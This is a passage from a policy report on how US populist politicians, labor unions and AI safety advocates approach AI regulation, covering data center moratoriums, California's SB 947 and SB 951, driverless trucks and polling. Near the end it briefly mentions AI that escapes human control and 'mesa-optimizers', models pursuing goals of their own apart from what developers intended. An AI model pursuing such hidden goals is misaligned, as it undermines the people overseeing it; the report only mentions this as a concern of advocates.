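Several current AI company employees, including an OpenAI safety researcher, endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), which described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sanders kept campaigning on the issue after the midterms. In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a "national emergency" and compared it to an unsafe toy or a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which the authorities would investigate or shut down. These comparisons make his argument easier to follow for people who have never read a forecast about superintelligence. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* reported that he still listed jobs, privacy, democracy and children's well-being among his concerns but put human survival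 above them.

Ocasio-Cortez has focused more narrowly on data centers. She leads the moratorium bill in the House, where several other Democrats support it. When reporters asked about Sanders's call to halt AI, her chief of staff declined to comment.

Casar also has a bill on everyday prices and pay, the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act. Under it, a company could no longer feed someone's personal data into software that decides what that person pays or earns. For example, if a delivery company's software learned that one driver always accepts low offers because his rent is due, the company could not use that information to pay him less than another driver. Casar said that Delta Air Lines already used such technology for fares, but Delta disputed that it sets prices based on personal data.

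He also wants to abolish super PACs, the committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. He believes consultants tell candidates to avoid discussing AI so that the industry's super PACs won't target them. One of them, Leading the Future, spent about $8 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety laws, in a New York congressional primary. In promoting the superintelligence ban, Casar said that cutting-edge AI faces less regulation than a food truck, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. Of the six politicians, he has the proposal closest to an hourly worker's daily life, though the ban has drawn far more attention.

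### Where left and right agree and where they part

| Politician | Whom they blame | Harms they stress | Rules they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Silicon Valley companies; in 2025 also transhumanists | Harm to children, power bills, job losses | Testing, disclosure and liability; since November 2026 also a data center moratorium |
| Steve Bannon | Technology "oligarchs" and the Chinese Communist Party | Job losses, catastrophe | Government approval of models, by presidential order |
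| Ron DeSantis | Big Tech | Harm to children, strain on power and water | State laws |
| Bernie Sanders | Billionaire "AI oligarchs" | Loss of human control, job losses, inequality | Superintelligence ban, development pause, data center moratorium, public ownership |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Large technology companies | Power costs, climate change, job losses | Data center moratorium until Congress passes a broad AI law |
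| Greg Casar | Technology companies and their super PACs | Unfair prices and wages, loss of human control | Ban on personalized prices and wages; superintelligence ban |

Populist politicians agree most about whom to blame. On September 15, 2026, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington event organized by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. Bannon praised Sanders's summary of the risk and told the audience that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

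Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. Their positions overlap a little, because the Sanders bill lists export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad. But a treaty requires some trust in Beijing, which Bannon lacks. His plan could also delay domestic rules for years, since they would have to wait for a complete technological quarantine.

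Left-wing populists want new taxes, while right-wing populists want to end existing tax breaks. Marshall has criticized data centers' tax breaks. Tom Leonard, a Republican who ran for governor of Michigan on a one-year data center moratorium, called for "cutting off the corporate welfare", according to Axios' *AI's populist moment*. Neither position is close to Sanders's 50% stock tax. Voters on the two sides may disagree less than the politicians do, since Blue Rose Research found that Trump voters and Harris voters were about equally likely to prefer a tax on AI companies over a tax on large fortunes. Ending tax breaks might be the easiest first step for the two sides to agree on, because Democrats such as Illinois Governor JB Pritzker have done it too.

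Unions divide left-wing and right-wing populists less predictably. Left-wing populists treat unions as natural allies, yet the building trades oppose the data center moratorium. Hawley has courted unions, and in 2025 he introduced a bill to speed up first contracts for newly organized workers. But his AI bills rely on federal agencies, courts and public disclosure, and do not give workers more power to bargain over how an employer uses AI.

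Religion is central to Hawley's argument and mostly absent from Sanders's. Hawley objects to AI's builders because they want to be more than human, while Sanders objects because they turned humanity's collective knowledge into private wealth. A churchgoing voter might find Hawley's argument more natural, though the left can use religious language too. Ro Khanna, a progressive representative from California, cited the pope's encyclical on AI when asked about Sanders's proposed halt.

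The two sides differ less over how much power the state should have over AI than over who in government should hold it. Bannon, in his letter, and Sanders, in his bill, both propose requiring government approval before dangerous models are released. Bannon would give that power to the president, while Sanders would have Congress create a department with permanent legal duties. Hawley relies more on liability, which leaves much of the enforcement to courts and injured people. Non-college voters tend to be less supportive of federal AI offices than of simple limits on companies, so they should be more receptive to Sanders's ban than to his department.

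### The opposing case among Republicans

Most Republican leaders reject the populists' proposals, mainly because they want growth and fear that China will overtake the United States. The SANDBOX Act, proposed by Texas senator Ted Cruz, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations that predate the technology so they could test products. Cruz also wants federal law to preempt state AI rules, because he thinks 50 different sets of rules would hold American companies back. Hawley opposed preemption in 2025, and the Senate rejected it 99–1, but Cruz said afterward that he would keep trying. Cruz argues that the values of whichever country wins the race will dominate AI, which gives conservatives worried about what chatbots teach children a reason to want American companies to move quickly.

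Trump presents AI as a source of prosperity. In his September post he predicted that AI and data centers would do more for economic development than oil, gold or the internet. He complained that slow permits had driven Google to plan a plant in Finland, and he asked why an industry's leaders would request rules that could bankrupt them. Johnson, the House speaker, has been less dismissive of regulation. He conceded that Congress might "potentially" need to set guardrails, but he ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose the race". Later that month AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they carry no legal penalty.

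This case has some appeal for working-class voters because data centers bring construction jobs and local tax revenue. Its weak point is electricity costs, an issue on which Trump has moved toward the populists. He said he would have signed a bill by Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, that would make technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment their data centers need, but Senate Democrats blocked it. So a Republican can defend rapid AI development and still promise that households won't pay for it, which leaves Hawley with less to distinguish him.

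Some conservatives think Trump is sacrificing his own voters to win over the tech industry's. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a source who told the Washington Post that the Republican Party was trading millions of votes across the country for thousands from wealthy people in tech, in places it will never win. This is one anonymous person's opinion and doesn't show that millions of voters would leave the party.

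### The opposing case among Democrats

The Democrats' dispute is quieter, because few of them defend the industry. Mark Warner, a centrist senator from Virginia, worked with Hawley on layoff reporting, but his own plan for AI agents relies on competition and consumer protection. He released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in late June 2026. It would require large platforms to let users bring an independent AI agent of their choice. The agent would have legal duties, such as safeguarding users' data, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce them. A shopper could then use her own agent on a retailer's site instead of the retailer's. Casar would ban a harmful practice, whereas Warner would try to give people better tools to protect themselves. Warner's approach is easier to reconcile with a growing industry, but it does not help workers whose employers have already replaced them.

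Likely Democratic presidential candidates have mostly avoided taking a position on an AI pause. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building uncontrollable machines. None embraced it, and about half, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, did not respond. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing it, saying that a pause was fine, "but then what?" The lack of stronger criticism suggests that the Democrats saw a risk in opposing the call as well as in supporting it.

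The same politicians were much more willing to talk about electricity. Mark Kelly's spokesperson opposed data centers in communities that don't want them, and aides to Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make the centers pay their own energy costs. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna supported a pause on building them, and Khanna supported it in only three states.

The candidates may be cautious for at least three reasons. Endorsing a halt could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, as Casar argues, and could also lose them the support of construction unions. Or they may think Sanders is wrong about the technology. Some of the candidates became more specific in September, after AI company employees gave public warnings. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI, and Newsom ordered faster implementation of a California law on independent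 oversight of AI companies. Both measures place duties on developers but stop well short of a halt.

Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thinks the delay is a strategic mistake. He asked what would happen if Vice President JD Vance became the first major candidate after Ocasio-Cortez to endorse a data center moratorium. Democrats who endorsed one after him would look late. Vance would have to break with Trump's policy, but Hawley, a Republican with presidential ambitions, has already broken with it.

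### Do these politicians follow working-class opinion or create it?

Most politicians followed public opinion on data centers. Sanders was an exception, becoming the first member of Congress to support a moratorium in late 2025, when most Democrats whom reporters asked rejected the idea. Over the next year voters turned sharply against the projects, and candidates in both parties changed position. By the summer Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for senator in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium, and Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee for governor of Ohio, wanted a conditional one. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro and Pritzker reversed their support for data centers. Marshall explained his sympathy for local moratoriums by saying "people in Kansas are on fire". Within two weeks of his party's defeat, Hawley called for a national moratorium.

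These politicians were following voters in general, though. Graduates oppose local data centers about as often as non-graduates do, so a candidate can respond to that opposition without considering class.

When Sanders called for a halt to advanced AI in August, hardly any prominent politician agreed with him. But a minority of non-graduates already preferred a ban on more powerful AI to guardrails, so he did not create that opinion. AI still ranked low among voters' concerns, so a well-known politician who talks about a ban every week may do more to make voters care about the issue than to change their minds about it.

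Politicians can also persuade voters to worry less. Trump reaches more Republicans than Hawley and Bannon do. If party loyalty partly explains why Republicans worry less about AI than Democrats do, his enthusiasm for AI is probably limiting concern among the non-college Republicans whom right-wing populists hope to lead.

We have little direct evidence about whom the populist message attracts, and what exists is not encouraging for a working-class strategy. Graduates and Democrats were the most likely to tell Quinnipiac that AI's leaders do not represent their interests, so they are likely to be more receptive at first to attacks on AI oligarchs. Such attacks might still win over non-graduates, many of whom had no view on the question. Hawley's appeals to parents and people who pay electricity bills may suit non-graduates better, because these appeals don't depend on a prior opinion of AI's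 leaders.

The organized supporters of these proposals are not a cross-section of the working class. AI company employees endorsed the Sanders bill. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that conservative activists and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute signed the letter to Trump. Such endorsements can get a proposal into the news, but a candidate can learn almost nothing from them about how working-class people would vote.

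A survey experiment could test whether politicians shape voters' opinions on AI regulation or follow them. Researchers would describe the same rule to everyone, attribute it at random to Sanders, Hawley, Trump or nobody, and compare the answers by education and party. If non-graduates supported the rule equally whoever proposed it, the politicians would be following an existing opinion. If Hawley's name raised support among non-college Republicans, he would be helping to create that support. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on these proposals.

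## Where do labor unions stand on AI rules, and where do they split?

Unions want a say in how employers use AI. They mostly ask for human decisions, advance notice and bargaining before software takes over someone's work, and the program of the country's main union federation does not include a halt to AI development. Unions disagree most about data centers, because building them provides a lot of construction work. Unions have made more progress on AI rules than the populists in Congress. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions pushed for in 2026.

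### The AFL-CIO's program

The AFL-CIO is a federation of 65 unions that represent 15 million workers, according to Fortune (2026). In the summer of 2025, the federation set up a task force to press for state AI laws, after the Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on them. The task force planned to help unions bargain over AI and to write model bills that states could copy, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* reported. Its leaders are Lorena Gonzalez, head of the California federation, and Chrissy Lynch, head of the Massachusetts federation.

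In October 2025 the federation launched its national program, the Workers First Initiative on AI. The principles in AFL-CIO's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2025) include these demands:

- Employers should negotiate with unions before they introduce AI. If it costs jobs, workers should get advance notice, income support and retraining.
- A human should review automated decisions about pay, schedules, discipline, hiring and firing, and workers should be able to appeal.
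- Workers should know what data their employer collects about them, and have to agree to it.
- Companies should get consent from creative workers, and pay them, before training AI on their work.
- Employers and AI companies should be liable for harm, with large financial penalties.
- Unions should have a voice in publicly funded AI research and in what AI the government buys.

The document puts bargaining first, and bargaining most separates the unions from Josh Hawley, whose bills leave enforcement to agencies and courts. A union that can negotiate over new technology does not have to wait for Congress to set a standard.

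Union leaders often justify the program by comparing AI with NAFTA. The AFL-CIO argues that trade agreements and earlier automation enriched companies and investors while working families bore the cost. Gonzalez said on a podcast, "We cannot allow AI and technology to be our next NAFTA." The comparison is a good argument for settling workers' terms before employers adopt AI, since compensation may never come afterward. But NAFTA was a single agreement that Congress could have voted down, while AI spreads through thousands of separate decisions by employers, so unions have to fight it in many places at once.

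Rob Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that supports the tech industry's position, thinks this campaign will slow wage and economic growth. He told the Washington Post that progress often comes from technologies that replace workers, such as elevator operators, and that unions should push for better programs for people who lose their jobs. The AFL-CIO wants those programs too. They disagree about whether workers should also have some power over an employer's decision to automate.

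At the AFL-CIO's convention in Minneapolis in June 2026, delegates easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech's profits and working people. Much of the discussion there was about AI, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* lists five practical demands from the resolution on jobs: worker-centered AI policies, protections for workers AI might replace, limits on surveillance, mandatory bargaining over new technology, and protection of creative work. Delegates also backed a ban on electronic shelf labels in grocery stores, arguing that the labels threaten jobs and make it easier to raise prices.

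### Bargaining over AI

Unions can restrict AI through contracts, without new laws. The Culinary Workers Union has won the right to advance notice when casinos introduce new technology, and unions of journalists and screenwriters have won provisions such as oversight of AI in the workplace, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). In 2023 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike and won a requirement that studios get performers' consent and pay them before using AI to copy their image.

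SAG-AFTRA reached another tentative agreement in May 2026, this time without a strike. Studios agreed not to use AI-generated characters unless they "bring unique value to a production", according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. Studios could probably argue that saving money on extras counts as unique value, so the clause's effect depends largely on how the union enforces it.

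Employers want contracts that leave them free to change course as the technology develops. An attorney for employers told Bloomberg Government that even a clause giving management the right to decide about AI usually requires it to notify the union and discuss the effects. Unions do best where they represent most of an industry's workers, as in the casinos. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, pointed out that bargaining is limited because only about 10% of workers have a union.

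In Washington, unions have mostly tried to block changes they consider harmful. Donald Trump's March 2026 plan for AI legislation asked Congress to override state AI laws and speed up permits for data centers, and union leaders objected to both. The override would threaten the state laws that unions see as their best chance of protecting workers without a union contract.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

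California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. Governor Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). He shared the concern behind the bill but thought it would force businesses to send notices about "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive.

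The author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, returned in 2026 with SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30. It will apply from July 1, 2027. Suppose a warehouse's software rates a worker as too slow and recommends that her employer fire her. Under the new law:

1. If the employer relies mainly on the software, a human has to check the recommendation against the data behind it or against other evidence, such as her personnel file or interviews with witnesses.
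2. If the evidence does not support the recommendation, or the reviewer finds it misleading, the employer cannot use it to fire her.
3. If the employer does fire her, it has to tell her in writing that it relied mainly on software and that a human reviewed the decision.
4. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the software used.

The law covers public and private employers of any size, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The law would not save the worker's job if she really was slower than her employer wanted.

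Legislators weakened the bill before it reached Newsom. According to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), they removed workers' right to sue for damages, which leaves enforcement to the state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors. They also replaced a right to a copy of a year's data with a right to a description of the data. They changed "worker" to "employee" and deleted "deactivation", gig companies' term for cutting a driver off from their app. The final law therefore probably excludes drivers who work as independent contractors, although software manages them more closely than almost anyone else.

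The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each firing counts as one violation, a company that fired 100 people based on a computer's output would pay $50,000, which a large employer could easily afford. The possibility of having to rehire them is a stronger deterrent.

The law also gives unions bargaining power, because a collective agreement can waive it if the agreement meets certain conditions, including specified wages and its own protections against AI. Employers who want to avoid the review process therefore have a reason to offer their unionized workers better terms.

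### Layoff notices

The California Federation of Labor Unions also sponsored SB 951, which addresses layoffs caused by AI. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, described the bill as it stood in April 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the version Newsom signed.

| | April 2026 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 90 days | 60 days, as state law already required |
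| Smallest layoff covered | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 employees, at sites with 75 or more |
| If a company stops hiring for a job because of AI | It has to notify the state | The state has to study the problem by 2028 |
| Other vacancies at the company | Displaced workers get first bid at larger employers | No such right |

The bill had already shrunk by June, when it required 60 days' notice and covered only layoffs of 50 or more workers, according to an attorney's analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026). If a call center with 200 employees replaced 40 of them with a chatbot, the April version would have given those 40 three months' warning and first claim on other jobs there. The signed law would not cover them because the layoff is too small.

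The law requires employers that already have to give notice of a mass layoff to also state how many jobs they are cutting because of AI, which tasks it will take over and what type of system will do them. The state will publish quarterly totals. Hawley and Mark Warner want similar reporting nationwide. But under the state law, the employer initially decides whether AI was a substantial cause, so a company that would rather blame a weak economy could do so.

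### Driverless trucks

Unions have done worse with bills to keep a human operator in every self-driving truck. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in autonomous vehicles weighing 10,000 pounds or more, according to *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) from CARB, the state's air regulator. A narrower bill, AB 33, would have banned deliveries to homes and businesses by vehicles without a human operator. The Assembly passed it with support from both parties, and a California Assembly press release (2025) quoted a Teamsters leader who accused Big Tech of putting profits above workers and public safety. The bill went to the Senate's inactive file in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025).

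California's Department of Motor Vehicles then wrote regulations, without a new law, that let companies seek permits to test and deploy heavy driverless trucks, and the Teamsters sued (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). In its August 5 announcement, Teamsters California (2026) accused the department of getting around its legal obligations. Within two weeks the department had begun issuing test permits, with Aurora and Kodiak among the first recipients (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026).

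Colorado's legislature passed its own human-on-board bill in 2025, by 55 to 9 in the House and 27 to 8 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, vetoed it because he thought it could hold back technology that makes roads safer, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*.

Unions have had more success at stopping bills they dislike. By May 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO had blocked proposals favorable to driverless vehicle companies in at least eight states that year, including New York and Virginia, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). Blocking a bill is easier because it has to survive several committees and votes, and its opponents need to win only once. But this works only where a company needs a new law before it can operate, and in California a regulator's decision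 was enough.

### Did the threat over endorsements work?

Union leaders had told Newsom that his decisions on their AI bills would affect whether they supported him for president. At a Sacramento press conference earlier in 2026, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler and several state leaders gave the same warning to any candidate who wants working people's votes, according to the Maritime Trades Department's *Federation*. In April, Shuler promised to make AI a key issue in the midterms also (Ryan, 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*).

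Newsom vetoed several union-backed AI bills in 2025 and signed most of them in 2026. The pressure may have worked, but it is hard to be sure because the bills had changed and public opinion had moved against AI. SB 947, for example, requires a notice only when an employer relies mainly on software to punish or fire someone, which meets much of his objection to SB 7. Newsom still got no promise of support in return, and an AFL-CIO spokesperson told Johnson that it was too early to talk about an endorsement.

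### Different jobs, different interests

Each union's demands depend on how AI affects its members. Nurses worry about losing their authority over care as well as their jobs. Jamie Brown, president of National Nurses United, told the AFL-CIO convention that billionaires have every interest in "de-skilling and replacing us". California nurses sponsored one of the bills Newsom signed, which reserves clinical decisions for licensed professionals. He vetoed two others that would have protected health care workers. In Oregon, nurses won a law that bars AI systems from using the title "nurse".

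Drivers and dockworkers face machines that could do their whole job. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and the six-year contract they ratified in 2025 kept a ban on fully automated terminals. They could win the ban because a strike at a few dozen ports holds up much of the country's trade. Truck drivers are more scattered, and many have no union, so the Teamsters depend more on legislators. They also cite road safety, which gives other drivers a reason to support them.

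For many workers, surveillance is the more immediate problem. In testimony to a House committee, Steffens quoted a school bus driver who said that cameras meant to protect children now point at the drivers, and that managers use the footage in personnel matters. Nicolle Pillion answers patients' calls for the health care company Kaiser Permanente, where software scores her empathy. She has a hoarse voice and told Johnson that she has struggled with it. Another of the new California laws bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

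Call-center agents have some of the working-class jobs most exposed to AI. Their union, the Communications Workers of America, won a law requiring businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. The law protects jobs by giving customers a right they probably want anyway.

Public employees have a different complaint, partly about budget shortfalls that AI rules would not fix. In August 2026 their union, AFSCME, argued in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (AFSCME, 2026) that federal budget cuts had left states and towns short of money, and that officials were using AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services.

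Most of these unions can support one another with little harm to their own members. Nurses, for example, lose nothing if trucks keep their drivers. Supporting one another is harder on data centers, because a moratorium would take work away from members of the building trades unions.

### Why union leaders rejected a data center moratorium

At the June convention, Lynch and other leaders said they did not support the moratorium proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Axios reported that construction unions see data centers as a source of well-paid jobs and believe a halt would hurt their members. Lynch, who speaks for unions of every kind in Massachusetts, added that hospitals and universities need the computing power and that "we can build data centers responsibly".

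Solidarity probably matters as much as the jobs themselves. A federation that told electricians to give up work for the sake of office workers would have trouble asking the electricians for help later. But it can demand conditions on construction without losing their support, and union leaders' opposition to faster permits suggests they want to keep that option.

Supporters of a moratorium can reply that data centers, like the campus proposed for Lordstown, employ few people once they are finished. That is a good answer to a mayor who hopes for lasting jobs but a poor one to an electrician, who moves on to another site whenever a building is finished.

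A better argument for withholding permission to build data centers is bargaining power. AI companies need the centers urgently, so permission to build is one of the few things government can withhold that would make them negotiate. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would withhold it to win concessions including protection against job displacement, which the AFL-CIO's resolution also demands. Workers lose that leverage once the centers are running, and the AI inside them may replace members of a dozen other unions. On this view, the building trades are weakening the rest of the labor movement by helping to build the centers.

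The weakness of this argument is that one group would bear nearly all the burden. Electricians and pipefitters would lose work at once, in exchange for laws that might take Congress years to pass and would mostly protect other people. Supporters could try to meet that objection by pairing a moratorium with public construction work that employs the same trades, such as building power lines. Without a measure like this, construction unions have little reason to trust that the pause will be short.

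Union leaders' position also differs from that of many working-class voters, most of whom do not build data centers for a living. A majority in the Working Families Power poll supported a pause on construction.

### Catastrophic risk and a halt

Union leaders sometimes sound like AI safety advocates. When the Workers First Initiative began, Gonzalez called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity" in an AFL-CIO press release. The "existential risks" raised at the Sacramento press conference were risks to workers, such as lost jobs, unsafe workplaces, and violations of privacy and civil rights.

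Neither the federation's principles nor the North Shore summary of the June resolutions mentions losing control of advanced AI or calls for a halt to its development. Individual unions can go further than the federation, but the omission matters because state leaders are turning the federation's program into bills.

Some of its demands would still serve people who worry about catastrophe. The principles include testing AI systems before and during use, legal liability for harm, and protection for workers who report misuse. A safety researcher at an AI company might need that protection. The Future of Life Institute found enough common ground to join a worker-centered letter to Congress.

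Supporting a halt is a bigger step for unions than supporting testing. Unions are used to negotiating how a technology is introduced, and the AFL-CIO's principles open with a future in which AI makes jobs better and safer. A halt would leave unions with less to negotiate, and the building trades could lose the same work they would lose under a data center moratorium.

### Whom voters trust to protect workers

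In May 2026 the AFL-CIO published polling conducted in mid-April by David Binder Research, a firm that has worked for Democratic campaigns. According to People's World, a left-wing news site, the sample was 1,164 registered voters, including an oversample of 364 union members for closer study, and the margin of error was ±2.9 points.

In a poll publicized by the AFL-CIO, 38% of voters rated unions positively on trust over AI and 12% negatively, which gives the net score of +26 that the federation advertises. The other half gave neither answer. The other institutions did much worse, with 17% rating the Democratic Party positively, 10% the Republicans and 6% employers. More than nine in ten supported job and privacy protections, but the headline of the federation's press release could give the impression that this many people trust unions most on AI.

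The AFL-CIO and People's World describe the question differently, so it is not entirely clear what people were rating. The AFL-CIO says it was which institution is most likely to protect workers from harm by AI, while People's World describes it partly as trust in unions for accurate information. Someone could easily believe what a union tells her about AI but doubt that it has the power to protect her.

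Unions look strongest among independents, 43% of whom rated them positively. The AFL-CIO says this is more than four times the Democrats' score and more than five times the Republicans', which means that under 11% of independents rated Democrats positively and under 9% rated Republicans positively. This could help a campaign without a party label reach working-class voters. But independents rated employers second, ahead of both parties, so a message that sets workers against bosses suits them rather poorly.

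Support for the proposals was so high that it is a poor guide to priorities. Ninety-five percent wanted a human to make the final decision on matters that affect a worker's employment, and 94% wanted to "fight back against misinformation", which few people would oppose. Stronger union contracts in general, the proposal that would help unions most, had the least support, at about 75%.

The press release calls the respondents "working people", but registered voters include retirees and business owners. It gives results by party, race, age and union household, but not by education or income. The poll is therefore decent evidence that voters prefer unions to the parties on this issue, but it doesn't show whether working-class voters do so more than others.

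### How far unions speak for working-class voters

Union contracts covered 16.5 million workers in 2025, an increase of 463,000, according to federal figures cited in the Connecticut AFL-CIO's *Press Room*. About one worker in ten belongs to a union, so most working-class people have never voted for a union leader or heard from one at work. In 2024, just under a third of public employees were union members, compared with about 6% of private-sector employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Few clerks in private offices, who have more reason than most to fear AI, belong to a union.

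Union members are also less distinctively working-class than they used to be. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group with close ties to unions, calculated in 2017 that 42% of workers under union contracts had at least a bachelor's degree, close to graduates' share of the vote in the 2024 House elections. If that share still holds, the 16.5 million workers under union contracts include about 9.6 million without a bachelor's degree.

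Several of the unions that talk most about AI represent college graduates. Teachers need a degree, and most registered nurses and many screenwriters have one. *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution from the teachers' union AFT, objects to technology that concentrates wealth and power in the hands of a few, much as Sanders does. These unions can draw attention to AI rules, but they may emphasize professional judgment and creative rights more than a warehouse worker would.

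Union members also don't always vote as their leaders recommend. In September 2024 the Teamsters released a poll of their members in which about 60% preferred Trump, and the union endorsed nobody. The AFL-CIO had endorsed Kamala Harris. Members can vote for Trump and still agree with their leaders about AI; a driver who does so may still want a human in every truck. But a union's endorsement may not deliver its members' votes, and the threat to withhold one probably worries a Democrat facing a primary, such as Newsom, more than it would worry most Republicans.

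Unions can nevertheless win rules for people they do not represent. SB 947 covers employees at every California workplace, unionized or not, even if they don't know who lobbied for it. Passing a bill like that takes staff, money and friendly legislators. Persuading millions of nonmembers to base their votes on AI would take much wider reach, which the AFL-CIO's growth plans would not provide. The federation aims to add at least 2 million members by 2032. Based on Shuler's figure of 163 million American workers, that would raise its share of the workforce from about 9% to 10%.

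## Do AI safety advocates reach working-class voters or put them off?

AI safety advocates seem to leave most working-class voters unmoved rather than put them off. Most Americans already believe that AI smarter than people would do harm, and non-graduates are about as willing as graduates to ban it until companies can control it. But talk of human extinction persuades the public less than talk of jobs or children, and for years advocates mostly tried to persuade officials and scientists. Any account of how working-class voters respond is partly guesswork, because none of the main message tests reports results by class.

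### How advocates make their case

Advocates' central claim is that companies may soon build AI that nobody can control, and that it could kill or disempower everyone. They call this existential risk and often cite experts to support their claim. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Advocates also often cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 5% chance of human-level AI leading to outcomes such as human extinction, according to *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025).

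The rules that advocates propose, such as safety tests, incident reports and a way to shut systems down, are more concrete, and a voter can judge them without special knowledge. The claim behind them is hard to check. She can see that her electricity bill has gone up, but she has to take a 5% chance of extinction on trust, from researchers she has never heard of or from the executives building the technology.

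For about a decade, AI safety advocates hardly tried to persuade working-class voters. Rich donors from the technology industry put hundreds of millions of dollars into grants and nonprofits meant to win over leading institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Some groups have since turned to social media. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen content creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their content covered AI's effects on society. ControlAI, a British group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for one video it paid an established creator to make with it.

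Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research told the fellows to drop jargon like "mesa-optimizers" (trained models that pursue goals of their own, which may differ from what their developers intended), because he said it means nothing to people outside safety circles. He practices on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, and has found that "I think we might all die" starts a conversation. But people can find a claim gripping without believing it, and view counts don't show whether the viewers have degrees.

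### Who the advocates are and who pays them

There seems to be no representative survey of safety advocates' education or jobs, so the evidence is indirect. The donors' grants paid to train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government, which have few professional jobs for people without degrees. Ladish was formerly a security engineer at Anthropic. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, and Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the safety group that has done most to court populists. Janet Oganah, a Berkeley fellow who posts mainly about AI and work, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "being in San Francisco makes you realize who is not in the room".

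The AI safety movement's money comes largely from people who got rich in technology. Its most influential donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, who were both early investors in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute started with $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and received about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, in 2021, according to World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026). Anthropic itself gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the movement's campaign network, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), a guide to the groups fighting over AI policy.

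This funding affects whom advocates have to listen to. A union is funded by its members' dues, and those members can vote its leaders out. The staff of a nonprofit that depends on a few donors can work for years without hearing from a cleaner or a truck driver, and they will notice only when they need votes.

### The charge of elitism

Critics on the left argue that existential risk is a preoccupation of privileged people and distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Some add that this suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a distant catastrophe than their current products. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later the Washington Post reported that "elite schools like Stanford" had become fixated on the AI apocalypse, which it called a hypothetical risk from the fringes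 of tech culture. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply to the *Nature* editorial, quotes both.

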